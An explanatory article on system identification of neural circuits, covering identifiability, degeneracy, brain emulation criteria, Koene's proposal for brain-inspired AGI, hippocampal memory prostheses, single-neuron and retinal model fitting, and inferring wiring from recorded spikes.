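# System identification of neural circuits and the path to brain-inspired AGI

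## What does it mean to identify a neural circuit?

A neural circuit is a group of nerve cells that influence one another's activity. Identifying a circuit means using measurements to build a model of which cells act on which, how strongly, and by what rule each cell turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends. Engineers call this kind of modeling system identification, and use it on aircraft, chemical plants and other systems that change over time under outside influence. For brains, it is a step toward brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal dynamics. Some researchers also see it as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle the open-ended range of tasks that people can.

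### Neurons and the tools for measuring them

A neuron is a cell specialized for signaling. It maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, and when incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond and travels along a fiber called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the contacts through which one neuron acts on another, usually by releasing a chemical that the receiving cell detects. An excitatory synapse moves the receiving cell's voltage toward the threshold, and an inhibitory synapse moves it away or keeps it from rising. A neuron usually either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (Kong, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this rule, called Dale's law, as one of the biological constraints that modelers build into their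 models. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a human has about 86 billion.

Experimenters mostly record neurons with electrodes or with light. An electrode is a fine conductor that picks up the spikes of nearby cells with millisecond precision, but modern probes reach only hundreds to a few thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging covers many more. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, so experimenters give the cells a molecule that glows in the presence of calcium and film the glow through a microscope. The method now reaches about a million neurons in the mouse cortex, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), but it often yields only 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to separate the individual spikes of many cells. Experimenters can also intervene in the circuit, which is called perturbation. With optogenetics,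 they make chosen neurons sensitive to light, then switch them on or off with a laser and watch what the rest of the circuit does.

Mapping the wiring requires dead brain tissue, which technicians fix chemically, slice into sections often just tens of nanometers thick, and photograph with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with the number of synapses in each connection. Information about how strong a synapse is or how readily a cell fires has to come from other sources, because electron microscopy reveals very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine these properties, as Zanichelli and colleagues point out.

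### What control engineers mean by it

Ljung, in *Perspectives on System Identification* (2008), describes the field as the building of mathematical models of dynamic systems from observed inputs and outputs. "Dynamic" means that the future depends on the past, and the standard way to write this down is the state-space form:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t); θ)

y(t) = g(x(t)) + noise

Here x is the state, which is everything about the system at time t that matters for what happens next. The input u comes from outside the system, θ is a list of fixed numbers called parameters, and y is what the instruments measure. The function f gives the state at the next time step, and g turns the state into a measurement.

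In a neural circuit, x holds the membrane voltage of every neuron, along with any slower chemical quantities that affect firing. The input u might be the light falling on the eye, or a current that an experimenter injects. The parameters θ include synaptic strengths, thresholds and the rates at which voltages decay. The measurement y is an electrode trace or the brightness of a patch of a calcium film, so it normally covers part of x, blurred and noisy. A widely used concrete case is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

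vᵢ(t+1) = λ·vᵢ(t) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t) + uᵢ(t)

Neuron i keeps a fraction λ of its voltage vᵢ from one step to the next (the rest leaks away) and adds its inputs. The term sⱼ is 1 if neuron j has just spiked and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢⱼ is positive for an excitatory connection, negative for an inhibitory one and zero where there is no connection. When vᵢ reaches a threshold hᵢ, the neuron spikes and its voltage resets. A connectome shows which weights are not zero, but it does not include λ or the thresholds, and it gives at most a rough indication of the size of the weights.

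Identification then proceeds in a loop. The modeler picks a family of models, searches for the θ that makes the model's output match the recorded data most closely, and checks the fitted model against data not used in the fitting. The last step matters because a brain model has a great many parameters, and a model that flexible will fit almost anything. For simple curve fitting, Ljung gives an approximation in which the expected error on new data is (1 + 2d/N) times the error on the fitted data, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of data points. With 100 parameters and 1,000 data points, the expected error is about 20 percent higher on new data than on the fitted data.

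The modeler can build more or less prior knowledge into the family of models. A black-box model is a flexible function fitted to inputs and outputs with no assumption about internal structure. A gray-box model takes part of its structure from prior knowledge, for example by setting wᵢⱼ to zero wherever the connectome shows no synapse, and leaves the rest to the fit. Prior knowledge shrinks the family, so the same data yield a more accurate model, provided that the smaller family still contains a good approximation of the true system. It can also make the search for the best fit harder. Ljung reports that, in tests on small linear gray-box models with six physical parameters, searches from random starting points found the best solution between 0 and 18 percent of the time.

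### Prediction, wiring and dynamics

"Modeling a circuit" can mean any of three tasks. Predicting activity means forecasting y from past measurements and inputs. Recovering the wiring means finding out which neurons connect to which. Recovering the dynamics means finding f and θ, so that the model responds as the circuit would to untested inputs and perturbations. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) aim to recover the worm's dynamics, and they treat prediction as a first step toward that goal and a way to catch wrong models.

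A circuit with two recorded neurons is enough to pull the tasks apart. Suppose that an experimenter flashes a light at an animal, and that after every flash neuron A spikes one time step later and neuron B two steps later. At least two circuits would do this. In the chain, the eye excites A and A excites B:

A(t+1) = u(t), B(t+1) = A(t)

In the fork, A and B have no connection at all. The eye excites A through a fast fiber and B through a slow one:

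A(t+1) = u(t), B(t+1) = u(t−1)

In both circuits A(t) equals u(t−1), so the two equations for B always give the same answer, and no sequence of flashes will make the circuits respond differently. If the animal has the fork and the modeler has fitted the chain, the model will predict every spike, even on new data, but it will contain a synapse that does not exist. Its dynamics will also be wrong. Silencing A would reveal this, because B would stop firing in the chain but keep firing in the fork.

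Noise in real neurons can help distinguish the two circuits. If A occasionally misses a flash because of noise within A itself, B will miss it too in the chain but not in the fork, so a long enough recording will show which circuit is present without any intervention. If the misses arise in the eye, upstream of both fibers, the two circuits again produce the same recordings.

A wiring diagram would not be enough to identify the circuit either. Suppose that electron microscopy shows a synapse from A to B, so the circuit is a chain. Each spike from A delivers an input of 2 to B, so B fires once per spike whether its threshold is 1 or 1.9. If an inhibitory neuron subtracts 0.5 at the same moment, the input drops to 1.5, and B fires only if its threshold is 1. Haspel and colleagues cite the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder for the general point that nobody can work out the dynamics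 of even two neurons from a wiring diagram without also knowing the strength and timing of the connections and the properties of the cells.

The same problem arises in models that neuroscientists argue over. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) considers three rival accounts of how a brain area reaches a decision. In the first, activity decays toward a single resting point; in the second, it adds up evidence along a line; and in the third, it falls into one of two wells. All three can generate trajectories that an observer cannot tell apart. Tolle and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about noise and smoothness, perturbations remove this ambiguity, up to relabeling, rescaling and shifting the hidden variables. The proof requires that, for every pair of hidden variables, some experiment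 intervenes on exactly one of them, for example by silencing it. Perturbation data alone were not enough. When the team fitted a linear model to simulated data from the two-well system, it merged the wells into one, because no linear model can have two. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) also found that accurate black-box predictors of activity in a simulated zebrafish missed the mechanism.

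### Identifiability and degeneracy

The chain and the fork raise the question of whether a model is structurally identifiable, meaning that its measurements, in unlimited quantity and without noise, could single out one set of parameters. A modeler can ask this before collecting any data, and the answer depends on the equations and on what the instruments measure. *Employing Observability Rank Conditions for Taking into Account Experimental Information a priori* (Villaverde, 2025) traces the concept to the control theorists Richard Bellman and Karl Johan Åström.

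Consider one neuron under calcium imaging, with activity x(t+1) = λ·x(t) + b·u(t) and brightness y(t) = c·x(t). Here b is the strength of the neuron's input synapse and c is how brightly the dye glows per unit of activity. Substituting one equation into the other gives

y(t+1) = λ·y(t) + b·c·u(t)

The film therefore determines λ and the product b·c, but not b or c alone. A strong synapse with a dim dye looks exactly like a weak synapse with a bright one. Alsammani (2026) stresses in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* that more data of the same kind cannot resolve such a parameter. A different measurement can resolve it, such as an electrode recording that calibrates the dye.

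A parameter that passes this test may still be impossible to determine in practice, because real data are finite and noisy and the stimuli may vary too little. If the light in the example never changes and the brightness has settled, only the ratio b·c/(1−λ) can be determined from the film, and not even λ can be recovered separately. Modelers call this a failure of practical identifiability, and better experiments can fix it. In intermediate cases, the data narrow a parameter to a few separate values. Villaverde cites a survey of over a hundred biological models in which this was true of about 5 percent of the parameters.

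Degeneracy means that many different parameter sets produce the same observed activity. The textbook analogy is the genetic code, where several three-letter "words" of DNA specify the same amino acid. The standard neural example, which *Brain's Best Kept Secret* retells, comes from Marder's work on the pyloric circuit, a small network that drives a rhythm in the stomach of crabs and lobsters. Two model networks with entirely different ion channel and synapse properties generate the same firing pattern, and recordings confirmed that real animals share the rhythm but differ in these properties. Degeneracy differs from redundancy, which *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) defines as duplication by interchangeable parts, because the parts of degenerate circuits are different and only match in some output.

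*Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) formally defines a circuit as degenerate if widely separated parameter sets give equivalent behavior, such as a similar frequency or burst pattern. Non-identifiability is stricter because the parameter sets must give identical measurements. A degenerate circuit may therefore be identifiable if someone measures more than its rhythm. Cells that behave alike in isolation can still respond very differently to the same perturbation. *Degeneracy in neuronal bifurcation landscapes* describes a simulation in which a change in the surrounding potassium concentration can reveal such differences. A model with the wrong one of several equivalent parameter sets can therefore match the circuit's behavior under the original conditions but fail when they change.

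### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, following a 2008 brain emulation framework by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and initial conditions, but does not necessarily reproduce the internal causal dynamics that generate them. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing those dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The chain model of a fork animal is therefore a perfect simulation as long as nobody manipulates A, but it is not an emulation.

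Their example is a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

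To make the distinction usable, Zanichelli and colleagues, in the web edition *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set minimal criteria. An emulation must

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- rest on an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, which are model neurons without internal geometry, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron;
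- operate at the timescale of spikes.

The web edition counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the brain's volume, while an earlier edition required 90 percent of the neurons. The five criteria are only an entry requirement. A model with perfect wiring and badly guessed thresholds could satisfy them all and predict almost nothing, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, to be scored against the biological original. They include learning in their broader scale of realism but not in the five criteria.

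### Koene's challenge to AGI researchers

Randal Koene (2012) presented this problem at an AGI conference in *Toward Tractable AGI*, arguing that the brain is a working example of general intelligence and that researchers could make use of it by applying system identification to many small pieces. Koene proposed predicting spikes first, because the senses and muscles communicate in them and learning depends on their timing, but warned that when measurements are coarser than the pieces, the parameters may not be unique. (Koene's "gray box" is a piece of tissue that one can stimulate as well as observe, which is not Ljung's usage.) Koene thought better scanners and recorders would not be enough, because someone still had to combine their data, turn the data into parameter values and validate the result, and asked specialists in system identification for help. These questions depend on one another.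 How finely to divide a brain determines what to measure in each piece. Whether anyone needs to slice the tissue depends on whether recorded activity can reveal the wiring, and if a connectome and a good predictor together still don't reveal a mechanism, experimenters will need perturbations as well. The worm, with its 302 neurons, is the obvious place to try all of this before estimating what a whole mammalian brain, with its learning and its chemistry, would require. Until that is done, there is little evidence for judging whether identification is what holds back brain emulation, and whether AGI has to wait for it.

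## Why not treat the whole brain as one black box?

A brain receives signals through the sensory nerves and sends commands to the muscles. An engineer could in principle treat everything in between as a single black box, record its input and output for a long time, and fit a function that turns one into the other. Koene thought this entirely unfeasible as a way to reproduce a brain's inner states along with its behavior, and proposed splitting the brain into many small black boxes that communicate.

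The modeler first chooses the behaviors of interest, such as recognizing objects or making decisions, because this choice determines which details the model can leave out. The next step is to choose which signals to model. Nerve tissue responds to electric currents, temperature, pressure and electromagnetic fields, among other things, but Koene judged that most of these signals are lost in noise and that spikes carry most of the information. The modeler then chooses boxes small enough to fit a model to, finds out which boxes can send signals to each other, and collects enough input-output data at each box to determine how it behaves.

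### Counting the coefficients

As an example of how to fit a box, Koene gives the Volterra series, which presupposes very little about what is inside. For one input x and one output y, it reads

y(t) = h₀ + Σᵢ h₁(i)·x(t−i) + Σᵢⱼ h₂(i,j)·x(t−i)·x(t−j) + Σᵢⱼₖ h₃(i,j,k)·x(t−i)·x(t−j)·x(t−k) + …

The sets of coefficients h₁, h₂ and h₃ are called kernels. If x is a spike train, h₁(5) is the effect of a spike that arrived five time steps ago. The coefficient h₂(5,8) is the combined effect of two spikes, five and eight steps ago, beyond the sum of their separate effects. For instance, an excitatory synapse that weakens with rapid use would produce negative values in h₂ for closely spaced pairs. The kernel h₃ contains the effects of triplets beyond those of their individual spikes and pairs. Wu, Deniz and colleagues (2018) note in *The unified maximum a posteriori (MAP) framework for neuronal system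 identification* that a Volterra series can in theory represent any nonlinear system with a finite memory.

This generality requires many coefficients. If the model takes M past input values into account, the third-order kernel has M(M+1)(M+2)/6 distinct coefficients, because the order of values within a triplet makes no difference. That comes to 171,700 for one input and 100 past steps. Ten inputs raise M to 1,000, because spikes from different inputs can interact too.

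| Kernel | One input, 100 past steps | Ten inputs, 100 past steps each |
|---|---|---|
| First order | 100 | 1,000 |
| Second order | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| Third order | 171,700 | 167,167,000 |

By Wu and colleagues' rule, accurate estimates require at least one data point per coefficient. With time steps of 10 milliseconds, the ten-input model would need at least 19 days of uninterrupted recording for a single output. For this reason, most neuroscientists who use these models stop at the second order. Even a second-order model of a whole brain would need more data than a lifetime of recording could provide. If the brain had a million input fibers, roughly the number in one optic nerve, the second-order kernel would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ coefficients, while a life of 80 years contains only about 2.5 × 10¹¹ steps of 10 milliseconds. A modeler can use less data by assuming, for example, that nearly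 all the coefficients are zero, but the model's accuracy then depends on that assumption.

More data would not solve the problem of memory. The series requires that past inputs stop affecting the output after a fixed time, but a person's answer to a question may depend on something learned forty years earlier.

Splitting the system into smaller boxes greatly reduces the number of coefficients. One box with 1,000 inputs has about 5 billion second-order coefficients, while a hundred boxes with ten inputs each have about 50 million in total. The smaller boxes can also represent more complicated behavior, because feeding one second-order box into another produces interactions of up to the fourth order. But the experimenter has to measure what passes between the boxes, deep inside the tissue, as well as what enters and leaves the brain.

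### A small box: the hippocampal prosthesis

Koene's main example of success came from the laboratory of Theodore Berger, which was building a prosthesis for the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories of events. Inside the hippocampus, a region called CA3 sends spikes to a region called CA1. Song, Chan and colleagues (2009) explain in *Nonlinear modeling of neural population dynamics for hippocampal prostheses* that a device to bypass damage there must predict the output spikes from the input spikes, then produce them by electrical stimulation. Neither step requires knowing how the tissue computes the output.

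The model is a Volterra model with neuron-like parts. According to the review *Memory Prosthesis*, kernels turn incoming spikes into a synaptic potential, a feedback term adds the aftereffect of the neuron's own last spikes, and noise represents everything unrecorded. When the total crosses a threshold, the model emits a spike. *A Hippocampal Cognitive Prosthesis* (Berger, Song and colleagues, 2012) describes a version for rats and its implementation on a chip. The review reports that rats with a chemically damaged link between CA3 and CA1 succeeded on a memory task over 90 percent of the time with the device and under 50 percent without it.

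*Nonlinear dynamical modeling of human hippocampal CA3-CA1 functional connectivity for memory prostheses* presents the first human model, which used recordings from epilepsy patients and included terms only up to second order. The model described its kernels with Laguerre functions, a family of smooth decaying curves. If five of these curves replace 100 separate time steps for each input, a ten-input model needs 1,275 second-order coefficients instead of 500,500.

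Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, then tried stimulation in patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for epilepsy monitoring. The patients saw an image and, after a short delay, picked it out from several others. While they studied the image, the model converted their CA3 spikes into a pattern of pulses for CA1. Short-term memory improved by 37 percent, and performance on a later recognition test improved by 35 percent. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, write that the trial had eight patients and that it is still unknown whether the effect holds in larger groups and on other tasks.

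The follow-up results are mixed. Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, sorted patients from the same pool by their history of head injury. Four patients with no such history scored 89.7 percent on the recognition test for images studied under model-based stimulation and 66.0 percent for images studied without it. They scored 67.5 percent with random pulses, which suggests that the pattern mattered, not just the current. Five patients with traumatic brain injury scored 73.6 percent without stimulation and 80.8 percent with the model-based pattern, but the standard error of the lower figure was 9.2 points, so this gain may be chance.

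*Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a different method in 14 patients. The team computed one fixed pulse pattern per patient for each category of image, such as animals or tools, and replayed it whenever an image from that category appeared. Memory changed significantly in 22.4 percent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by nearly two to one. The team attributed the inconsistent results to the low accuracy of the patterns. Matching the circuit's moment-to-moment output seems to have worked better than replaying a fixed pattern for each category, although no trial has compared the two methods in enough patients to be sure.

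Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) quoted a claim that the researchers had identified "a patient's own brain cell code or pattern for memory". In *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface* (2026), Dong Song, who helped build the system, explains more narrowly that the model reproduces the transformation from CA3 to CA1 and does not decode what the patient is remembering. It is still an open question whether stimulation could write a genuine experience into the hippocampus.

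The model also reveals little about the circuit. If the kernel from one CA3 neuron to one CA1 neuron is strongly positive, the two cells may share a synapse, the influence may pass through unrecorded cells, or the two may have no connection, like the two neurons in the fork. The prosthesis can work in all three cases, provided that the correlation holds. Better memory scores don't show which case is true either, because electrical pulses activate the surrounding tissue in ways that experimenters control imperfectly, as Song acknowledges.

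### What the shape of a neuron determines

Even a single neuron can be too large to model as one box. A neuron in the hippocampus or cortex can have thousands of synapses, and with 5,000 inputs and 100 past steps each, a second-order Volterra model of the cell would have about 125 billion coefficients. Koene favors smaller boxes, the compartments of a compartmental model. Such a model divides a neuron into short cylinders, each with nearly the same voltage throughout. The form of the equations is known from physics, so the modeler only has to find the constants.

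For cylinder k in an unbranched stretch of fiber, the cable equation is

C·dVₖ/dt = (Vₖ₋₁ − Vₖ)/R + (Vₖ₊₁ − Vₖ)/R − I(channels) − I(synapses)

Current flows in from the neighboring cylinders through the resistance R, leaves through channels and synapses in the membrane, and charges the membrane's capacitance C. An electron microscope image shows the radius a and the length L of the cylinder, and these give

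R = ρL/(πa²) and C = 2πaL·c

where ρ is the resistivity of the fluid inside the cell and c is the capacitance per unit area, about 1 microfarad per square centimeter. So shape determines R and C once ρ and c are known. Errors carry over, though. If fixing the tissue shrinks every fiber's radius by 10 percent, every calculated resistance will be 23 percent too high, and Koene points out that averaging many measurements does not remove a systematic error like this.

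The channel current is harder. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out its form in 1952 from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. Per unit area of membrane, it is

I(channels) = 0.3·(V + 54.4) + 120·m³h·(V − 55) + 36·n⁴·(V + 77)

with V in millivolts. The three terms are a constant leak, a sodium current and a potassium current. Each pulls the voltage toward the value at which that current stops: −54.4, +55 and −77 millivolts respectively. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each gate moves toward a target that depends on the voltage, at a speed that also depends on the voltage:

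τ(V)·dm/dt = m∞(V) − m

and likewise for h and n. When an input raises the voltage, m responds quickly and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further. This is the upstroke of the spike. Within about a millisecond, h shuts the sodium channels and n opens the potassium channels, and the voltage falls back.

The numbers 120 and 36 are the conductances with every gate open, and they reflect how densely the channels are packed in the membrane. They vary between cells and between parts of the same cell, and a cell's shape is no better a guide to them than to synaptic strength. Shape can help indirectly, because it often reveals the cell's type, which limits the channels likely to be present. Koene still expected many parameters to remain free even in small systems.

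### Fitting a single neuron

Someone therefore has to estimate the missing numbers from recordings, and a spiking neuron is an awkward thing to fit. Convergence proofs in system identification usually assume that the effect of a past disturbance fades. A neuron that fires rhythmically under a steady current violates this assumption, because one small nudge can shift the timing of every later spike. Burghi, Schoukens and Sepulchre (2020), in *Feedback Identification of conductance-based models*, found a way around the problem in the voltage clamp, the technique that Hodgkin and Huxley had used. An amplifier constantly compares the neuron's voltage V with a target r chosen by the experimenter and injects a current proportional to the difference:

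i = γ·(r − V)

If the gain γ is large enough, the neuron can no longer fire freely. Two copies that start in different states but receive the same target signal soon behave identically, so the effects of past disturbances fade.

The clamp also makes the calculation easy. If the modeler already knows how the gates respond to voltage, perhaps from a published library of channel types, the measured voltage determines m, h and n at every moment. The remaining unknowns in the Hodgkin-Huxley model are the capacitance, three conductances and three reversal potentials (the voltages at which the currents stop). Rearranging the equations turns these into seven coefficients of known quantities, which ordinary least squares can estimate. Burghi and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the true values as the recording gets longer. If the modeler includes channel types that the cell lacks,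 their estimated conductances will shrink to zero.

The theorem requires that the list of candidate channels include every type the cell has, with the correct gate behavior, and that the electrode measure the voltage without error. The target signal must also vary enough to tell the channels apart. Under these conditions, a neuron's parameters are identifiable in practice as well as in theory. Real neurons often don't meet these conditions. They may have channels that no library describes well, and an electrode at the cell body only loosely controls the voltage in distant dendrites, the branches that receive most of the synapses. Clamping is also slow and is done a few cells at a time.

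### Retinal circuits as a middle scale

Between the single neuron and the brain region lies the small circuit, in which an experimenter can control the input and record the output but not the cells in the middle. The retina is a good place to study this case. Its photoreceptors pass signals to bipolar cells, which excite ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Bipolar cells also excite amacrine cells, many of which inhibit the ganglion cells. Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, asked whether images and ganglion cell responses alone are enough to recover the strength of every connection. They described the circuit as

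f(x) = W₂·max(0, W₁x + b₁) + W₃x + b₂

Here x is the activity of the bipolar cells, W₁ holds their connections to the hidden amacrine cells, W₂ holds the connections from the amacrine cells to the ganglion cells, and W₃ holds the direct connections from the bipolar cells to the ganglion cells. The vectors b₁ and b₂ shift the thresholds and baselines. A hidden cell stays silent until its input exceeds its threshold, so the output has a kink at that point, and we can infer the cell's input weights from the positions of the kinks.

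They do so only up to a sign, however. For any number z,

max(0, z) = max(0, −z) + z

A hidden cell that responds to z can therefore be swapped for one that responds to −z if the direct route supplies the missing z. The two circuits produce the same output, but the hidden cell's input weights have opposite signs. Knowing that bipolar cells excite their targets rules out one of the circuits. Bagherian and colleagues proved that the data determine the circuit if the weights in W₁ are all zero or positive, every hidden cell has an input and an output, and no two hidden cells have proportional input weights. The data still allow harmless changes, such as renumbering the hidden cells or doubling a cell's input weights and halving its output weights. The proof assumes that the experimenter can set the inputs to negative values, which isn't possible if x stands for the activity of cells that can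 only be silent or active.

In simulations, the team built circuits with 36 or 96 synapses and tried to recover them from input-output data. A score of 1 meant that all the weights matched perfectly. With about 500 candidate connections, all with known signs, every circuit scored at least 0.9. Without the signs, recovery failed. For circuits that included a direct route, success also depended on ruling out most connections in advance on anatomical grounds. The choice of stimulus mattered when data were limited, and about 400 random checkerboards worked as well as 630 natural photographs.

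The researchers then recorded ganglion cells from mouse retinas and fitted a network with 417 free parameters to thousands of two-second videos and the cells' responses. Earlier experiments on one type, the transient OFF-alpha cell, had pointed to excitation from one group of bipolar cells and inhibition from another, through amacrine cells. The fits to all 14 cells of this type reproduced this arrangement and added an excitatory pathway that nobody had proposed for the cell. The agreement with earlier work is encouraging, but the new pathway remains a hypothesis because a real retina's circuit may not belong to the family of models under consideration, as the true circuit always did in the simulations.

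### When measurements are coarser than the boxes

Each of these cases worked at a scale where someone could measure what went into a box and what came out. Koene calls the places where such measurements exist reference points. If they are more widely spaced than the boxes, the modeler must fit several boxes together, and many combinations of parameters may explain the same data. Suppose that three neurons receive the same input u, and that an instrument records only their summed response:

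y = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)·u

If three neurons' weights sum to 6, the weights could be 2, 2 and 2, or 1, 1 and 4, or 9, −1 and −2. No choice of the shared input u can distinguish these cases, but driving the neurons one at a time would, even with the same coarse instrument.

This is why Koene's "gray boxes", which researchers can stimulate as well as observe, are valuable. The retinal model is also a gray box in the usual sense, because anatomy fixes many of its weights at zero. That would be true even if the experimenters had only watched the animal look around.

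Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is an extreme case of widely spaced reference points, since each point in the image covers many thousands of neurons. Koene considered it too imprecise for setting parameters but useful for checking a finished model, which should produce a realistic "virtual MRI". He hoped for recordings from every neuron, which no one has yet achieved in a mammal. Even with such recordings, it is not obvious how many input patterns a cell must receive before its parameters can be determined, or whether the experimenter must test pieces of dendrite separately.

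Koene also raised doubts about the starting assumptions. Glia, the non-spiking cells of the brain, may carry states that matter, and neurons can influence one another through electric fields without exchanging spikes. Learning changes synapses through a cascade of mechanisms, and a snapshot of the tissue does not show most of them. Koene advised testing the whole procedure on small systems, such as the worm and pieces of retina, and on artificial tissue. The program NETMORPH can grow virtual neurons with known structure, so a modeler can check whether a fitting method finds the right answer and how much data it needs.

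Making one measurement can also rule out another. A molecular "ticker tape", proposed in 2012, would record each neuron's spikes as copying errors in a strand of DNA inside the cell. Reading the DNA would require extracting it from the cells, which would leave no intact tissue to map with an electron microscope. This would matter much less if the recorded spikes were enough to work out which neurons connect to which.

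## Can the wiring be worked out from recorded activity?

Neuroscientists have long tried to infer wiring from recorded spikes, which would let them map a brain without slicing it. Under ideal conditions the inference is exact. It fails when some neurons go unrecorded, and it can fail even with every neuron recorded if the experimenter fits the wrong equations. Stimulating the neurons solves much of the problem, but the work required grows quickly with the size of the circuit.

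### From correlation to regression

The simplest method is correlation. For each spike of neuron A, the experimenter notes how long afterward neuron B fires, then plots how often each delay occurs. A synapse from A to B produces a peak at a delay of a few milliseconds. A third neuron also produces such a peak if it excites A and then, slightly later, B.

Regression can tell these cases apart if the recording includes the third neuron. Consider a linear network in which each neuron's activity, measured relative to its average, is a weighted sum of all the activities one step earlier, plus noise:

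x(t+1) = W·x(t) + e(t)

The weight Wᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron j on neuron i, and the noise e(t) is independent of x(t). Multiplying both sides by x(t)ᵀ and averaging over a long recording makes the noise term vanish, which leaves

C₁ = W·C₀, and therefore W = C₁·C₀⁻¹

Here C₀ is the equal-time covariance, a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together at the same moment. C₁ is the lagged covariance, which relates each neuron's activity to every neuron's activity one step earlier. C₀ has an inverse as long as no neuron's activity is an exact combination of the others'. Multiplying C₁ by this inverse removes the correlations between neurons caused by a common source, and the result is the true W.

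Equal-time covariance alone cannot determine the wiring. For example, two neurons might each receive independent noise of variance 0.64. In one circuit, the neurons are unconnected and each keeps 0.6 of its own activity from step to step. In another, each neuron keeps none of its own activity and excites the other with a weight of 0.6. In both circuits, each neuron has a variance of 0.6² + 0.64 = 1 and the covariance between them is zero, so C₀ is the same. C₁ differs, because each neuron's activity correlates with its own past in the unconnected circuit and with the other's past in the connected one. More generally, C₀ is symmetric, so it contains only N(N+1)/2 distinct numbers, while W has N² unknowns. For 100 neurons, C₀ gives 5,050 numbers for 10,000 unknowns.

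This is a serious problem for calcium imaging. Even at 30 images a second, a synaptic delay of a few milliseconds falls within a single frame, so much of the information about direction is lost.

### Models of spiking

Real neurons emit spikes, and their firing rates can't go below zero. The standard tool for such data is the Poisson generalized linear model, or GLM. In the version that Medvedeva, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable inference of functional neural connectivity at submillisecond timescales*, fitted to recordings from the rodent hippocampus, the firing rate of a neuron at time t has the form

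λ(t) = exp(b + Σ wⱼ(t − tₛ))

The sum runs over every recent spike, where j is the neuron that fired it and tₛ is when it fired. The baseline b sets the firing rate without input. The function wⱼ, called a coupling filter, describes how a spike from neuron j changes the rate at each later moment. If wⱼ equals 0.7 at a delay of 2 milliseconds, a spike from j doubles the rate 2 milliseconds later, since exp(0.7) is about 2. A negative value lowers the rate, as an inhibitory synapse would.

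To fit the filters, the modeler maximizes the log-likelihood, which is the sum of log λ at the spike times minus the integral of λ over the whole recording. A good model therefore gives a high firing rate when spikes occur and a low rate otherwise. The modeler fits all the filters together, as in linear regression, so if two neurons share an input that was also recorded, the model can attribute their correlation to that input rather than to a false link between them.

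Most GLMs divide time into bins of 1 millisecond or more. Medvedeva and colleagues point out that the effect of a synapse on firing rises and falls within 1 to 5 milliseconds, so even 1-millisecond bins blur its height and timing. Finer bins quickly use up a computer's memory. For 200 neurons, the input table takes 10¹⁰ to 10¹² bits, depending on the bins and the length of the recording. The team instead stored only the spike times and treated time as continuous. The excitatory connections they inferred in the hippocampus agreed with its known anatomy. This is reassuring, but matching the known connections between regions is a much weaker test than checking individual synapses.

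### A neuron that nobody recorded

All these methods can explain away only what the experimenter has recorded. Suppose that a hidden neuron Z has random activity of variance 1, independent from one step to the next. It drives A after one step and B after two, and A also has noise of its own, e, with variance 1:

A(t+1) = Z(t) + e(t)

B(t+1) = Z(t−1)

There is no synapse between A and B. A modeler who doesn't know about Z regresses B on A's previous value. A(t) contains Z(t−1), the same signal that reaches B at t+1, so the covariance between A(t) and B(t+1) is 1. The variance of A is 1 + 1 = 2. The regression weight is the covariance divided by the variance, or 0.5, although the true weight is 0.

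More data makes the estimate more precise but leaves it wrong. If the signals are Gaussian, the standard error is 0.5/√n after n time steps. After 10,000 steps it is 0.005, so the estimated weight of the nonexistent synapse is 100 standard errors from zero. Adding B's own past to the regression doesn't correct the estimate either, because B's past contains no information about Z(t−1).

A better algorithm would not help, because a different circuit produces data with the same statistics. Suppose A is random with variance 2 and excites B with a weight of 0.5, and B adds noise of variance 0.5. The variance of B is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, the covariance between A and B one step later is 1, and all other covariances are zero, as before. If the signals are Gaussian, the two circuits therefore have identical statistics. In the earlier chain and fork, the experimenter could use noise within A to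 distinguish the circuits because the time of each flash was known, but here the common signal is unknown. If the experimenter also recorded Z, a regression of B on A(t) and Z(t−1) would give the correct weights, 0 and 1.

### Paths through hidden neurons

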